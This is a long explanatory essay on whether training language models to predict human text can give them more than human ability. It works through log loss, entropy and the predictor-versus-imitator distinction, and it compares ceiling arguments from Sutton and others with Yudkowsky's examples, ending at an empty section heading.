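# Language models as predictors rather than imitators: does predicting human text require more than human ability?

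## What next-token prediction trains a model to do

A language model is a program that reads text and gives a probability to everything that could come next. Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, start their training on this task, using mostly human-written text. Developers then train them further, now partly with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs for succeeding at a task. People have long disagreed about how capable the prediction stage can make a model. Some hold that a model fitted to human writing can at best match the people who wrote it. Others answer that predicting what a person will write can take more ability than writing it, so training keeps rewarding ability past the human level. A third group agrees that the task has no human limit but doubts that this settles what a real model with limited computing power will learn.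 All three positions depend on details of how the task works and how developers score it.

A language model processes text as tokens, which Jurafsky and Martin (2026) define in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* as words or parts of words. Most English words are a single token, but words in other languages often take more. One 12-word German sentence in the textbook takes 27 tokens. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, about 50,000 in OpenAI's early model GPT-2. At every position in a text, the model outputs the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next, and these probabilities add up to 1. In the textbook's example, after "So long and thanks for", a model gives 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that".

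A base model, which has had no training beyond next-token prediction, outputs only such a list of probabilities. Jurafsky and Martin describe how developers turn a base model into an assistant by continuing its training on instructions paired with suitable responses.

### Scoring a prediction

During training, the model processes existing documents and, at each position, assigns probabilities to the tokens that could come next. The penalty, called log loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually follows. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2, 2 bits for 1/4, and about 10 bits for 1/1000. It ranges from zero, when the model gives the right token a probability of 1, to infinity, when it gives that token a probability of zero. A procedure called gradient descent then shifts the network's internal numbers slightly in the direction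 that would have reduced the loss, and this repeats over trillions of tokens.

*When can Optimally Trained Transformers Achieve Near-Lossless Token Prediction for non-Markovian Data?* (2026) points out that cross-entropy, the usual name for averaged log loss, takes no account of how close two tokens are to each other. If the author wrote "everybody", any probability the model put on "everyone" is as wasted as probability on "giraffe". So a model can favour a sensible sentence and still incur a high loss because the author wrote a different one.

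Log loss also measures how well a model compresses text. Lecture notes by Lascarides from the University of Edinburgh give the example of a seven-word sentence that takes about 168 bits to store as ordinary computer text. A code based on word frequencies alone reduces this to about 77 bits, and a code based on a model that also uses the preceding word reduces it to about 42.

Researchers often report perplexity instead, which is 2 raised to the power of the average log loss, so lower is better. If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/1000, the losses add up to about 13 bits, or 4.3 per token, and the perplexity is 20. This means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Without the third token, the perplexity would be 2.8. *Probabilistic Language Models 1.0* notes that perplexity is 1 for a model that is certain and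 right every time, and equals the size of the vocabulary for a model that spreads its probability evenly.

Top-1 accuracy, a cruder measure, counts how often the token the model rates most likely is correct. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) used both measures in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*. They warn that top-1 accuracy may underrate language models in comparisons with people, because training optimises the whole list of probabilities rather than the best guess.

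### The lowest loss a predictor can reach

Suppose the four probabilities after "So long and thanks for" are exactly right, so that "all" comes next in 44% of such cases. A model that outputs them still has an average loss of 1.75 bits, because the preceding words don't determine which word the writer chose. This unavoidable loss is called the entropy. A model that assigns each of the four words a probability of 1/4 has an average loss of 2 bits. One that assigns 0.97 to "all" and 0.01 to each of the others has an average loss of 3.74 bits, even though its top-1 accuracy is 44%, the same as the perfect predictor's.

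In general, write $p$ for the true probabilities of the next token in some context and $q$ for the model's. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{w \sim p}\left[-\log q(w)\right] = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$$

The left side is the expected log loss and $H(p)$ is the entropy. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log \frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$ when the tokens come from $p$. The formula follows from splitting $-\log q$ into $-\log p$ plus $\log \frac{p}{q}$ and averaging each part. For the three models above, the divergences are 0, 0.25 and 1.99 bits.

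The divergence is never negative. The average of a logarithm cannot exceed the logarithm of the average, and the ratio $\frac{q}{p}$ averages to at most 1 under $p$, so $\log \frac{q}{p}$ averages to at most 0. The divergence is the negative of that average, and it is 0 only when $q$ equals $p$ on every token. Only the true conditional probabilities therefore minimize expected loss. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) uses this standard result as its starting point for studying what language models learn. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, prove the same identity for whole documents, where the total loss exceeds the entropy by exactly the divergence.

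The writer's ability affects this formula only through $p$, the probabilities of what they end up writing. The formula also leaves out how much computation it takes to calculate $p$, which can limit a real model.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) defines "time-bounded entropy" as, roughly, the average loss of the best model that runs within a given time limit, where "best" counts the length of the model's own program as well as its loss. It can be much higher than the ordinary entropy. The clearest example in the paper is a pseudorandom generator, a short program that stretches a secret seed of $k$ random bits into a much longer string of $n$ bits. The seed fixes the whole string, so the string's entropy is only $k$ bits. But if secure generators exist, as cryptographers believe but nobody has proved, then no predictor whose running time grows as a fixed power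 of the length can do noticeably better than guessing. With that limit on running time, the string's time-bounded entropy is close to $n$ bits.

The same researchers found a gap of this kind in a trained network. They used rule 30, which repeatedly updates a row of cells, each 0 or 1, setting a cell's next value from its present value and those of its two neighbours. They ran the rule for eight steps and trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to predict the starting row and the final row in one order or the other. The network's loss fell to the entropy when the starting row came first but stayed above it when the final row came first, although the entropy of the pair is the same in both orders.

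A loss that has stopped falling is hard to interpret because part of it is entropy, which comes from the many choices open to a writer, and part comes from the model predicting less well than it could. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) points out that the loss on a given word does not show how much comes from each; finding out would require asking humans.

### Predicting a text and producing one

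The same network can do two jobs. To score a text, one feeds it in and adds up the log losses on the tokens that are there. To write a text, one draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. In the textbook's example the draw gives "all", and the model then puts 0.77 on "the". (A setting called temperature adjusts the draw: near 0 the likeliest token always comes out, and above 1, as lecture slides from Vassar (2025) show, the probabilities flatten towards pure randomness.)

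Unlike the writing job, the scoring job has a right answer. Here, a text's "generator" means whatever produced it, which could be a person, a program, or a person recording events they did not control. An imitator only has to produce output that could pass for the generator's, while a predictor is scored on the probability it gave to what the generator actually produced.

If computation were unlimited, the distinction would hardly matter, because anyone who knew the probability of every whole document could work out the probability of every next token, and vice versa. Cao and Vempala stress that this equivalence no longer holds when computation is limited, because some texts are easy to produce as a whole but very hard to continue from the middle.

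Finzi and colleagues ran a small experiment comparing the computation needed to produce a text with the computation needed to predict it. Their program draws 32 random bits, runs four steps of rule 30 on them, deletes the first $h$ bits of the input, and outputs the remaining input followed by the result. Producing such a string is easy for any $h$. A language model trained to predict the result reduced its loss to $h$ bits, the minimum possible given the missing information. But the computation it needed grew exponentially with $h$, which is consistent with trying all $2^h$ possibilities for the missing bits and ruling out those that conflict with the output seen so far. The program that generated the data does no such search. These are toy data, and the hidden causes of human writing may be easier to infer. Still, the experiment shows that predicting a text can require a procedure that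 producing it did not, and that ordinary training can find that procedure when the problem is small enough.

"Predictor" here describes how the model is scored, not what happens inside the network. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* explains this distinction using a study by Anthropic of how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. This is clearly a next-token problem, and the researchers found that the network tracks its position in the line using helical curves in a six-dimensional space, which it rotates to compare one quantity with another.

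### Training an imitator instead

Another training method comes much closer to training a model to imitate. In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) trained two networks against each other. The generative network turns random noise into samples, such as pictures of handwritten digits. The discriminator receives a sample and estimates the probability that it came from the real data. Training alternates between improving the discriminator's ability to distinguish real samples from generated ones and changing the generative network so that the discriminator errs more often. The researchers compare the generative network to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police.

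The generative network only has to produce pictures that get past the discriminator, and they don't have to match any particular picture. It also doesn't represent the probability of a given sample, so Goodfellow and colleagues had to generate many samples and fit a smooth curve around them to estimate how likely their network was to produce the test data. A next-token predictor, by contrast, has to assign a probability to a text that somebody else chose.

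With unlimited capacity and a perfect discriminator, the two methods have the same optimum, where the generative network reproduces the data distribution exactly and the discriminator can only answer 1/2. They differ in how they penalize a network that falls short of it. If a generative network never produces one kind of document that makes up 1% of the data, but otherwise gets everything right, its log loss is infinite because it gives zero probability to texts that do occur. Under the adversarial objective, the same omission adds only about a hundredth of a bit to the loss, even with a perfect discriminator, by the formula that Goodfellow and colleagues derive. A limited discriminator may miss the omission altogether. Goodfellow and colleagues also report a related failure in practice, where the generative network collapses onto too few different outputs.

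It is easier to turn a predictor into an imitator than the reverse. Cao and Vempala prove that, for recurrent networks, an older type of network, minimising next-token loss is enough to produce text that no discriminator below a chosen size can tell from real text when given a window of $k$ tokens. The training itself uses no discriminator. The guarantee covers networks whose running time may grow exponentially with $k$, so it applies more to the objective than to any model in use.

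*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) uses this contrast to make the best-known version of the argument against a human ceiling. It concludes that GPT models face a much harder training task than adversarial networks do.

### What "superhuman" can mean here

People in this dispute use "superhuman" in at least four ways, and evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

- A model can be broader than any one person. By Jurafsky and Martin's account the Qwen3 models trained on 119 languages and dialects and Google's Gemini on 140. No human reads that many, but the model need not beat a native speaker in any of them.
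- It can be better than people at one skill. Finzi and colleagues mention AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman play in board games without any human games to learn from. Its example therefore has no direct bearing on what human text can teach.
- It can be better than the authors at the thing they wrote about. A model that had seen only the diagnoses of mediocre doctors, and diagnosed more accurately than every one of them, would qualify, even if better doctors elsewhere still beat it. The idea of a ceiling set by the training text is mainly a denial of this.
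- It can be better at the prediction task itself. Shlegeris and colleagues call even small language models superhuman in this sense, in a paper that also describes the models of its day as generally rated below people at answering questions and writing code.

The shared word also covers three separate claims. The first is that predicting human text perfectly would take more than human ability, so the task has no ceiling at the human level. The second is that once a model has reached human ability, further gains in ability still lower its loss, so training rewards them. The third is the factual claim that actual models have surpassed the people whose text they learned from.

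A single good example can show that the task has no human ceiling. Showing that training rewards greater ability takes more evidence, because the loss that remains at the human level might come mostly from spelling habits, random strings and other things that nobody would count as ability. Finding out whether models have passed the human level requires measurement. Readers commenting on Yudkowsky's essay talked past each other over these distinctions. Some defended the essay as a claim about what the training objective keeps rewarding, while the main objection was that knowing the minimum of a loss function tells us little about the loss that a particular, limited system will reach.

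## The view that human text sets a ceiling

*Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?*, an essay about a hypothetical future GPT model, contains one of the clearer statements of the case for a ceiling, although the essay argues against it. The argument, which the author heard at a housewarming party, has three steps.

1. People wrote the text that the model learns to predict.
2. A good enough model of those people would predict the text as well as anything could.
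3. Once a network contains such a model, no extra knowledge or skill can lower its loss, so training stops rewarding either.

If this view is right, a network that perfectly imitated a human writer would gain nothing from more text, a larger size or more computing power.

Log loss seems to support the argument, since it is lowest when the model's probabilities match those of the writers. Finzi and colleagues, who reject the idea of a ceiling, describe how people infer one from this. If training only fits a model to the process that produced the data, a skill missing from that process should be missing from the model too. On this view, any remaining difference between the two is a failure caused by too little data or a network that is too limited.

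However, the claim that a model of the writers is enough doesn't account for the difference between producing a text and predicting one. A copy of a writer can produce texts, but predicting the next word of a half-finished text also requires working out who is writing and what they have in mind. The opposing view starts from the difficulty of this step, which the ceiling argument leaves out.

The ceiling can't be average human ability, because training text has a huge number of authors and a perfect predictor has to cover all of them. One commenter under the essay pointed out that experts specialise, and that a model matching every expert in their own field would be far more capable than any one person. *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM* ("FOOM" is slang for an AI improving itself explosively) adds that groups of people write Wikipedia articles and scientific papers slowly, with many rounds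 of editing, while a large enough model should learn to produce such text in one pass. A careful believer in the ceiling would therefore set it, for each subject, at the best work that any person or group has written down.

### What a perfect predictor would write

Another argument for a ceiling is based on the model's output instead of its loss. *Thinking about the brain* notes that if training succeeded completely, no statistical test could tell text sampled from the model from real texts. The samples would contain human insights and mistakes as often as human writing does.

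Suppose 70% of the people who answer a medical question in writing get it right, and the other 30% repeat a common mistake. A predictor that gives the right answer a probability of 0.7 and the mistake 0.3 has an average loss of 0.88 bits, compared with 2.0 bits for one that gives them 0.99 and 0.01. Training therefore penalises a model for giving the right answer more often than the people who wrote the text did.

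*LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM* makes the same point about whole people. A very large model might portray someone with an IQ of 100 better than any novelist or improvising actor could. That would be a superhuman skill, but the person it portrayed would still have an IQ of 100.

In a forum discussion in 2025, one commenter used this idea to forecast a plateau. The commenter argued that current models are fundamentally predictors of what a human would say, so they will end up with far wider knowledge than any person, intelligence not far above the human level, and perhaps less creativity. After someone pointed to Yudkowsky's essay, the commenter accepted that predicting a particular person can take more intelligence than that person has, but kept the forecast. On this view, a predictor of human text could at most predict what a human *thinks* a superintelligence would say. This version of the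 argument assumes that the ability a model uses to predict people won't show up as better thinking in what it writes. It doesn't need the claim that training stops rewarding ability at the human level.

That is a strong assumption, because the argument from output limits only what a model writes by default, and the network may compute a good deal more. Suppose people who write "17 × 24 =" continue with 408 nine times out of ten and otherwise make a slip, such as writing 308 after forgetting a carry. To predict this well over many such multiplications, a network needs to compute the right product and also predict the usual slips. Text sampled from it will still be wrong one time in ten, as human text is, even though the network computed the right product every time.

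Setting the temperature near zero can be enough to get the better answer, since the model then writes 408 every time. Another commenter under *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* suggested that this could make a model more accurate than the people whose text it learned from, because people's errors are partly random and the most likely continuation may be one that no single person produces reliably. Researchers have tested this with models trained on the games of weak chess players. But the method fails when most authors make the same mistake. If the 70% in the medical example were wrong, the model would repeat their mistake every time.

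A prompt can help by making the text look like an expert's work, but only up to the level of the experts available to predict. One commenter wondered whether a model given the words "Here is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that has been verified extensively" would continue with a valid proof, even if nobody in the training data could have found one. That would require extrapolation, because the text after such a heading in existing human writing is usually a flawed proof or fiction, and a perfect predictor of that writing would usually produce one of those too.

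So ordinary samples from a base model are a poor test of what it can do. But an ability nobody can draw out is not much use, and in practice this is the most important part of the argument from output.

### How far past its data a model could reach

*LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM* allows that developers could prompt or tune a model to simulate people more intelligent than anyone who wrote its training text, but claims that this will only work up to a point. There is a little text by people with IQs up to about 160, four standard deviations above the mean, and essentially none from beyond 200. The essay guesses that a model could extrapolate from this to an IQ of 180, maybe 200, perhaps 220, and allows 240 to be generous.

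This is because only some effects of higher intelligence are easy to extrapolate, such as greater speed, fewer slips and a larger vocabulary. It is much harder to work out what a more intelligent person would do with problems that less intelligent people never solve, or how several new abilities of this kind would combine. It is even harder to predict the work of someone who grew up among equals and learned from teachers just as able. The essay's main evidence comes from films, where genius characters tend to make a familiar set of mistakes because their writers were not geniuses.

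To get any further, the simulated people with an IQ of 240 would have to write a new training set at least as large as the present internet. The essay assumes that a model simulating an IQ of 240 needs 2.4 times as much text as one simulating an IQ of 100, and that each piece of text takes 2.4 times as much computation to produce. The total computation is then nearly six times what it would take to simulate the writing of the first internet, and it rises again at every later stage.

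These numbers are guesses, and IQ is a poor scale for them because it ranks people against a population. On a normal curve, fewer than one person now alive would be expected to reach 200, so nobody knows what 240 would mean. The essay tries to fix this by treating IQ as proportional to the computation a simulation needs, which is another assumption. The qualitative argument doesn't need the numbers, but it does assume that the model's ability comes from simulating people like those who wrote its training text. A model could work out how to predict an experiment's result, for example, without simulating anyone.

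The essay's postscript also makes a large exception for fields where software can check answers quickly and easily, which include mathematics, simulated physical environments and perhaps coding. In these fields, a model's own successful attempts can become training data, so the essay says models might go far past human level. It adds that AI mathematicians could reach that point long before AI scientists, whose results take longer to verify.

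### Sutton's objection

Researchers who favour reinforcement learning often give the ceiling as a reason for it. *What Broke & Why* (2026) discusses how to teach a model when to search for more information. It argues against simply adding more example searches from people or a stronger model: "Imitate them perfectly and you match them. You do not pass ..." This argument concerns a later stage of training, where every example demonstrates the behaviour the developers want. It doesn't carry over directly to pretraining, the initial stage of next-token prediction, because the documents used there are much more varied.

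*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) applies the idea to human data in general. David Silver worked on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning. They argue that imitating humans, on its own, "has not and likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence" across many important topics. They write that new theorems and scientific breakthroughs lie outside what people understand, so existing human data doesn't contain them. They think the same ceiling applies to reinforcement learning when people score a model's answers without seeing the consequences, because the model can't discover strategies that the raters undervalue.

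Silver and Sutton also worry that a system trained on human text would inherit human errors. A system that had learned from human thought 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one from 300 years ago by Newtonian mechanics. People moved beyond each explanation by running experiments, and Silver and Sutton argue that without such contact with the world, a system would become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge". Their example works well as a claim about what a model would write by default, but is less convincing about what the text contains, since astronomers had published observations of Mercury that disagreed with Newton's theory decades before Einstein explained them.

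The claim is about imitation alone, so a model that proves new theorems after reinforcement learning doesn't refute it. Silver and Sutton themselves cite AlphaProof, which started from about 100,000 human-made formal proofs, generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Sutton went further in an interview that Dwarkesh Patel published as *Richard Sutton* (2025). Patel suggested that a language model must build a model of the world to emulate trillions of tokens of internet text. Sutton disagreed. He said that people have models of the world, and that language models mimic people. They have "the ability to predict what a person would say", but not to predict what will happen. Patel objected that next-token prediction is prediction of what comes next, and that the model updates when it is surprised.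 Sutton replied that the next token "is what they should say", not the world's response to it.

Sutton's description fits a model in conversation, where the next token is the model's own output and its weights (the network's internal numbers) stay the same however the user responds. It doesn't fit pretraining, where the next token comes from a document and gradient descent adjusts the weights according to the loss. Sutton comes close to describing pretraining this way a moment later, when he denies that prediction is a goal: "Tokens come at you, and if you predict them, you don't influence them."

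Many documents report things that happened to their writers. A person writes the sentence that gives the result of an experiment, but the result depends on the world. Sutton's objection that a model learns about people and not about events therefore holds only if nearly all that matters in the documents is what people chose to say.

He also complains that language models have no goal and don't learn from what happens to them in use. Even if he is right, we can't infer from this how capable pretraining can make a model.

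By 2026 Sutton was putting more emphasis on how much information text contains. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he says language models gained enormously from absorbing the internet, but he expects its finite information to hold them back eventually, because the world is so much larger. Javed, his former student and co-founder of a new company, gives the example of a drone that has to navigate by echolocation. He argues that if developers rely on data that people design, a human expert must first work out what the drone needs to learn. This version of the argument requires only that most of what is worth learning is missing from the text, and doesn't depend on how log loss treats human-level ability.

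### Facts that no text depends on

Some facts missing from human text can't be learned from it. *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* gives the example of the genome of the next pandemic virus. Nobody knows it, so it doesn't appear in any document, and training doesn't reward a model for predicting it correctly. Nor does training reward a model for predicting any other unrecorded fact, as long as nothing people have recorded depends on that fact.

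*A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) proves a related limit on how accurately a system can infer what a speaker meant from the words alone. The limit depends on how much information the words carry about the meaning. In one test, models had to recover a pronoun that the speaker may have dropped from a sentence. The theoretical limit was 94% accuracy. A simple baseline reached 85%, partly because about four fifths of the pronouns had not been dropped, and large models trained on web-scale data did not do much better.

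A bound of this kind applies to any reader, human or not, who has only the words. It is a limit on information and would be the same however clever the writers were. The ceiling argument requires a limit set by the writers' *ability*, and the missing genome doesn't show that one exists.

The essay's other example, a theorem too difficult for anyone to prove, differs from the genome because a proof would follow from axioms already in the text. A predictor with enough computing power could therefore find the proof without new information. Training would reward even part of that work only if some document reflects the result. For example, mathematicians printed long tables of prime numbers, which reflect the theorem describing how primes thin out, well before anyone could prove it.

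## The view that predicting text is harder than writing it

In April 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, answered the ceiling argument in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. He asks readers to imagine sitting in a box and guessing the next word of every text on the internet. He thinks this task keeps getting harder past the level of the smartest person who wrote any of those texts, because predicting a text can take more intelligence than its writer has.

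The earlier post *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* reached the same answer with a different argument. It argues that people write about things outside themselves, so a perfect predictor would have to model those things as well as the people. The post suggests picturing the whole universe as the author of the internet, with humans as the part that touches the keyboard.

Both works argue by example. Two of Yudkowsky's examples are special cases where prediction amounts to code-breaking: large numbers listed with their prime factors, and cryptographic hashes followed by the text that produced them. The rest come from more ordinary language, and some of these support his claim much better than others.

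### Records of events

Yudkowsky points to news stories and the results sections of scientific papers. The writer already knows what happened and only has to report it, while a predictor has to guess it. A commenter under the earlier post said that people wouldn't have needed to run the experiments if they could predict the results sections.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a medical example in *Aren’t AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A doctor's report describes a patient who became confused and developed tremors on the third day in hospital, and breaks off just before the result of a blood test for ammonia. The model gives "elevated" a probability of 70% and "normal" 20%, and spreads the rest over other words. The doctor, who only has to copy down the result, writes "normal". The model's loss is 2.3 bits,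 and gradient descent raises its score for "normal" in proportion to 0.8 (1 minus the 0.2 it assigned) and lowers its score for "elevated" in proportion to 0.7.

One such correction needn't make the model better at medicine, since 70% may have been the right estimate. Suppose 70% of patients whose reports read like this one have elevated ammonia and the rest have normal levels. Once the model assigns 70% to "elevated" and 30% to "normal", the corrections in the two directions cancel out over many reports, and the average loss settles at 0.88 bits. Now suppose half of these patients were taking a drug mentioned earlier in their reports, and ammonia is elevated in 95% of those taking it but only 45% of the others. A model that learns to use the mention of the drug reduces its average loss to 0.64 bits, whether or not any doctor knows about the drug's effect.

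*The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a 2026 AGI Friday newsletter that credits Yudkowsky and Soares with the idea, describes doctors recording the histories of patients with a new disease that none of the doctors understands. A bat farmer comes in with a cough and later develops a fever, which the model has to predict. The newsletter concedes that a weak model could guess this because "cough" and "fever" often appear together. Training therefore rewards a theory of the disease only to the extent that the theory predicts better than such associations do.

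In *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, also on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a model trained on texts written up to 1601 that has to predict each position of Mars in Tycho Brahe's journal. Brahe never found the laws of planetary motion, which Johannes Kepler later worked out from his data, but a model that had found them would predict his entries better. If the model's typical error shrank to a quarter of its former size and it adjusted its confidence to match, its log loss would fall by about 2 bits for every position Brahe recorded.

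*An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (2023) also suggests that a model might find cycles in astronomical records that the observers had missed. Its reason, however, is that a model may start with different assumptions from a person's and so detect different patterns.

A model could also predict the motion of Mars fairly well without discovering any laws, because log loss rewards accurate predictions regardless of how the network makes them. Astronomers before Kepler forecast the planet's backward turns using circles that moved on other circles. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves note that language models trained on orbits have failed to apply Newtonian mechanics.

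These examples also support the argument only if the earlier text, or other documents, contain signs of the event that people fail to read. Greater ability doesn't help to predict the result of a fair coin toss in a news report, because no predictor can beat 1 bit on it. Medicine probably has many such unread signs. Stock prices, another of the same commenter's examples, may have few, because traders already compete to find them.

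Some outcomes are also easier to predict because the model has already seen them, either earlier in the same document or in another one. A scientific paper usually states its main finding in the abstract, which makes much of the results section easier to predict. When a thousand articles report the same election, a model can predict many of them using what it learned from the others. Such cases reduce how often training rewards foresight, but training still rewards it when the outcome is new to the model.

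The medical and astronomical examples show that a model of the writers would not always be the best possible predictor of their text, because the doctor and Brahe would each predict their own records less accurately than someone who understood the disease or the orbit. Yudkowsky and Soares say that this lets models trained on prediction surpass people "in principle", but they leave open whether language models in particular will learn enough to automate science.

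### Games between chess engines

The main example in *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* is a collection of games between copies of Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human player. The program chose the moves, even if a person typed them. A model that could play at Stockfish's level would therefore have a lower loss on these games than one that played like a strong human.

In the medical example, the doctor's part was easy and the predictor's was hard, but in this one choosing the moves is already beyond any human. A system trained only to imitate Stockfish games would also need superhuman chess ability if its discriminator could tell good moves from bad ones. The example refutes the idea that human ability produced all the text, but it gives no reason to think predicting is harder than writing. Someone who believes in a ceiling could accept the example and raise the ceiling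 to the best person *or program* whose work appears in the text.

The post's chess example helps with the problem of eliciting an ability. The post offers two definitions of "learning chess". Under the first, some part of the network works as a chess engine. Under the second, someone could build a short, fast chess program by repeatedly giving the model the opening of a game labelled as Stockfish against Stockfish and playing whatever move it predicts. Superhuman moves are the right prediction after that label because real documents with the label contain them. In contrast, no real document with a heading that announces a proof of the Riemann hypothesis contains a valid one.

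The post doesn't claim that a GPT model would learn superhuman chess, since the network's design might not allow it. Stockfish examines millions of positions before it moves, and a language model can do far less computation per token.

### Sutskever's remark

Yudkowsky generalises from such cases, saying that learning to predict text means learning to predict "the causal processes of which the text is a shadow". This is his version of a remark he credits to Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI.

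The likely source is a conversation between Sutskever and NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on 15 March 2023. NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023) quotes Sutskever as saying that a network trained to predict the next word learns "some representation of the process that produced the text". In the fuller transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he adds that the text is "a projection of the world". "Shadow" therefore seems to be Yudkowsky's paraphrase, and a fair one. In an interview with Patel, Sutskever made the stronger claim that predicting the next token well means understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token".

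Sutskever argues that a network can only compress text very well by using whatever made the text regular, including facts about the world and about the people writing. As early evidence he described a small network that OpenAI had trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. The researchers found a single unit in the network that tracked whether the review was favourable. This supports the claim that prediction uncovers hidden causes, but any human reader can judge whether a review is favourable, so the result is little evidence on whether prediction requires more than human ability.

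When Patel asked whether next-token prediction could surpass human performance, Sutskever gave another argument. One could ask a capable enough model what a person with great insight and wisdom would do, and it might extrapolate from ordinary people to this imaginary one. He thought this would work "to a pretty decent degree" but not indefinitely. *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM* tries to put a limit on this kind of extrapolation. Sutskever's argument here is less secure than the one about causes, because training can't score the model on documents by a person who doesn't exist.

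### Text that took hours to write

Predicting text can also require inferring causes inside the writer's head. In his conversation with Huang, Sutskever imagined a detective novel whose last page is about to name the murderer. The novelist chose the culprit and planted clues to fit, while the predictor has to work backwards from the clues. This is a good example of prediction being harder than writing, though many readers work out the answer. The reward is also small, because with eight equally likely suspects, solving the mystery saves only 3 bits, once, in a book of perhaps 100,000 tokens.

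In *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a physics professor who thinks silently about a student's question before answering. They argue that a model able to predict such an answer the first time it appears must reason about physics at least as well as the professor. If so, predicting the best human thinkers requires ability at least equal to theirs, though this argument doesn't show that it requires more.

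Yudkowsky argues that predicting text can be harder than writing it, not just equally hard, because writers can take more time. People may spend hours or days writing and revising a text. A transformer computes each token's probabilities in a fixed number of sequential layers, which Yudkowsky assumes is about 200 steps for GPT-4. He says that someone can take an hour to write a rap battle, while the training objective rewards the model for predicting it on the fly.

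However, the comparison exaggerates the model's disadvantage. The model goes through its layers again for each token, so it gets 200 steps per token rather than 200 for the whole piece. It also has all the earlier words in their final, edited form. If the first line of a couplet ends in "fire", part of the work of finding the next rhyme is already done.

Text is hard to predict when it gives a result without the work behind it. A report might say that a week of calculation gave the answer 7,313 but show none of the steps. To predict that number, a model would have to do the calculation, or find a shortcut, in a single pass. This mostly rewards speed, since a person with a week to spend on the same token could do as well. Doing a week's thinking in a moment would still be a superhuman and very useful ability, but the fixed number of steps per pass is a reason to expect a real network to fail.

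### Errors and the actress

Yudkowsky argues that training rewards a model for *predicting* writers' mistakes, in reply to the ceiling view, which treats them as something the model will copy. Predicting which mistake a particular person will make takes detailed knowledge of that person, even though making the mistake takes no skill.

The multiplication example from the previous section shows how much this knowledge can lower a model's loss. Suppose that people still get 17 × 24 wrong one time in ten, but that their errors are now split evenly among ten different wrong answers. A model that predicts from these frequencies alone has an average loss of 0.80 bits. If it can also predict which error each writer is prone to, but not when the writer will make it, its loss falls to 0.47 bits. If it can predict both, its loss is zero. This knowledge doesn't help an imitator, because all ten wrong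 answers look equally human.

How much a predictor can gain by modeling people's mistakes depends on what causes them. A student who always forgets to carry when adding leaves evidence of this in earlier answers. But a mistake caused by a moment's distraction may follow no visible pattern, in which case even a perfect predictor can only predict how often such mistakes happen.

Yudkowsky then compares the predictor to an actress. If she knows somebody well enough to foresee their mistakes, she can play that person, including the mistakes, without being as error-prone herself. He and Soares develop the comparison in *Won’t LLMs be like the humans in the data they’re trained on?*, where the actress has to predict each individual drunk in a particular bar. Getting drunk would make her worse at this, because she might confuse drunk Alice with drunk Carol. If someone kept adjusting her brain to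 improve her predictions, the adjustments would tend to keep her sober.

This comparison is a good answer to anyone who judges a model's ability by the mistakes in its output. A sober actress can play a drunk, and a chess master can play like a beginner. But acting doesn't give a performer abilities she lacks. An actress playing a chess master can copy his frown and his way of holding a piece, but she can't find his moves unless she can play at his level. The comparison explains how a model could be more capable than the character it is playing, but Yudkowsky has to rely on his other examples to show that training produces such a model.

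### Made-up words

In what Yudkowsky calls perhaps the simplest example, somebody asks you to make up random words, and you say "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo." He imagines a mind that hears the first three words, perhaps reads all your social media posts, and then assigns a 20% probability to "mongo".

Suppose for simplicity that "mongo" is a single token in a vocabulary of 50,000. A model that spreads its probability evenly over the vocabulary gives it 1 in 50,000, for a loss of

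$$-\log_2 \frac{1}{50{,}000} \approx 15.6 \text{ bits}.$$

Yudkowsky's imagined mind has a loss of

$$-\log_2 0.2 \approx 2.3 \text{ bits}.$$

The speaker, meanwhile, pays nothing. Whatever you say is a correct answer to the request, and had you said "mingo" instead, that would have been correct too. The predictor saves 13.3 bits by making "mongo" 10,000 times more likely than an even guess would. (A real model would beat the even guess easily, because invented words follow the sound patterns of the speaker's language. It would also probably have to predict "mongo" in several pieces.)

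This example separates predicting from speaking more clearly than any other, because the speaker's task isn't difficult at all. But the 20% is an assumption. If your choice of "mongo" depended on random brain activity that left no trace in your earlier words, the high loss would be entropy, and no mind, however large, could reduce it. Yudkowsky says that GPT models are not at this level.

Even if the assumption holds, the skill is guessing what a particular person will say. A mind with that skill would be superhuman at prediction, but that skill alone wouldn't give it more knowledge of medicine or mathematics than the speaker has. The doctor's report is a less dramatic but better example of ability in the subjects people write about.

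### From "no ceiling" to "harder than being human"

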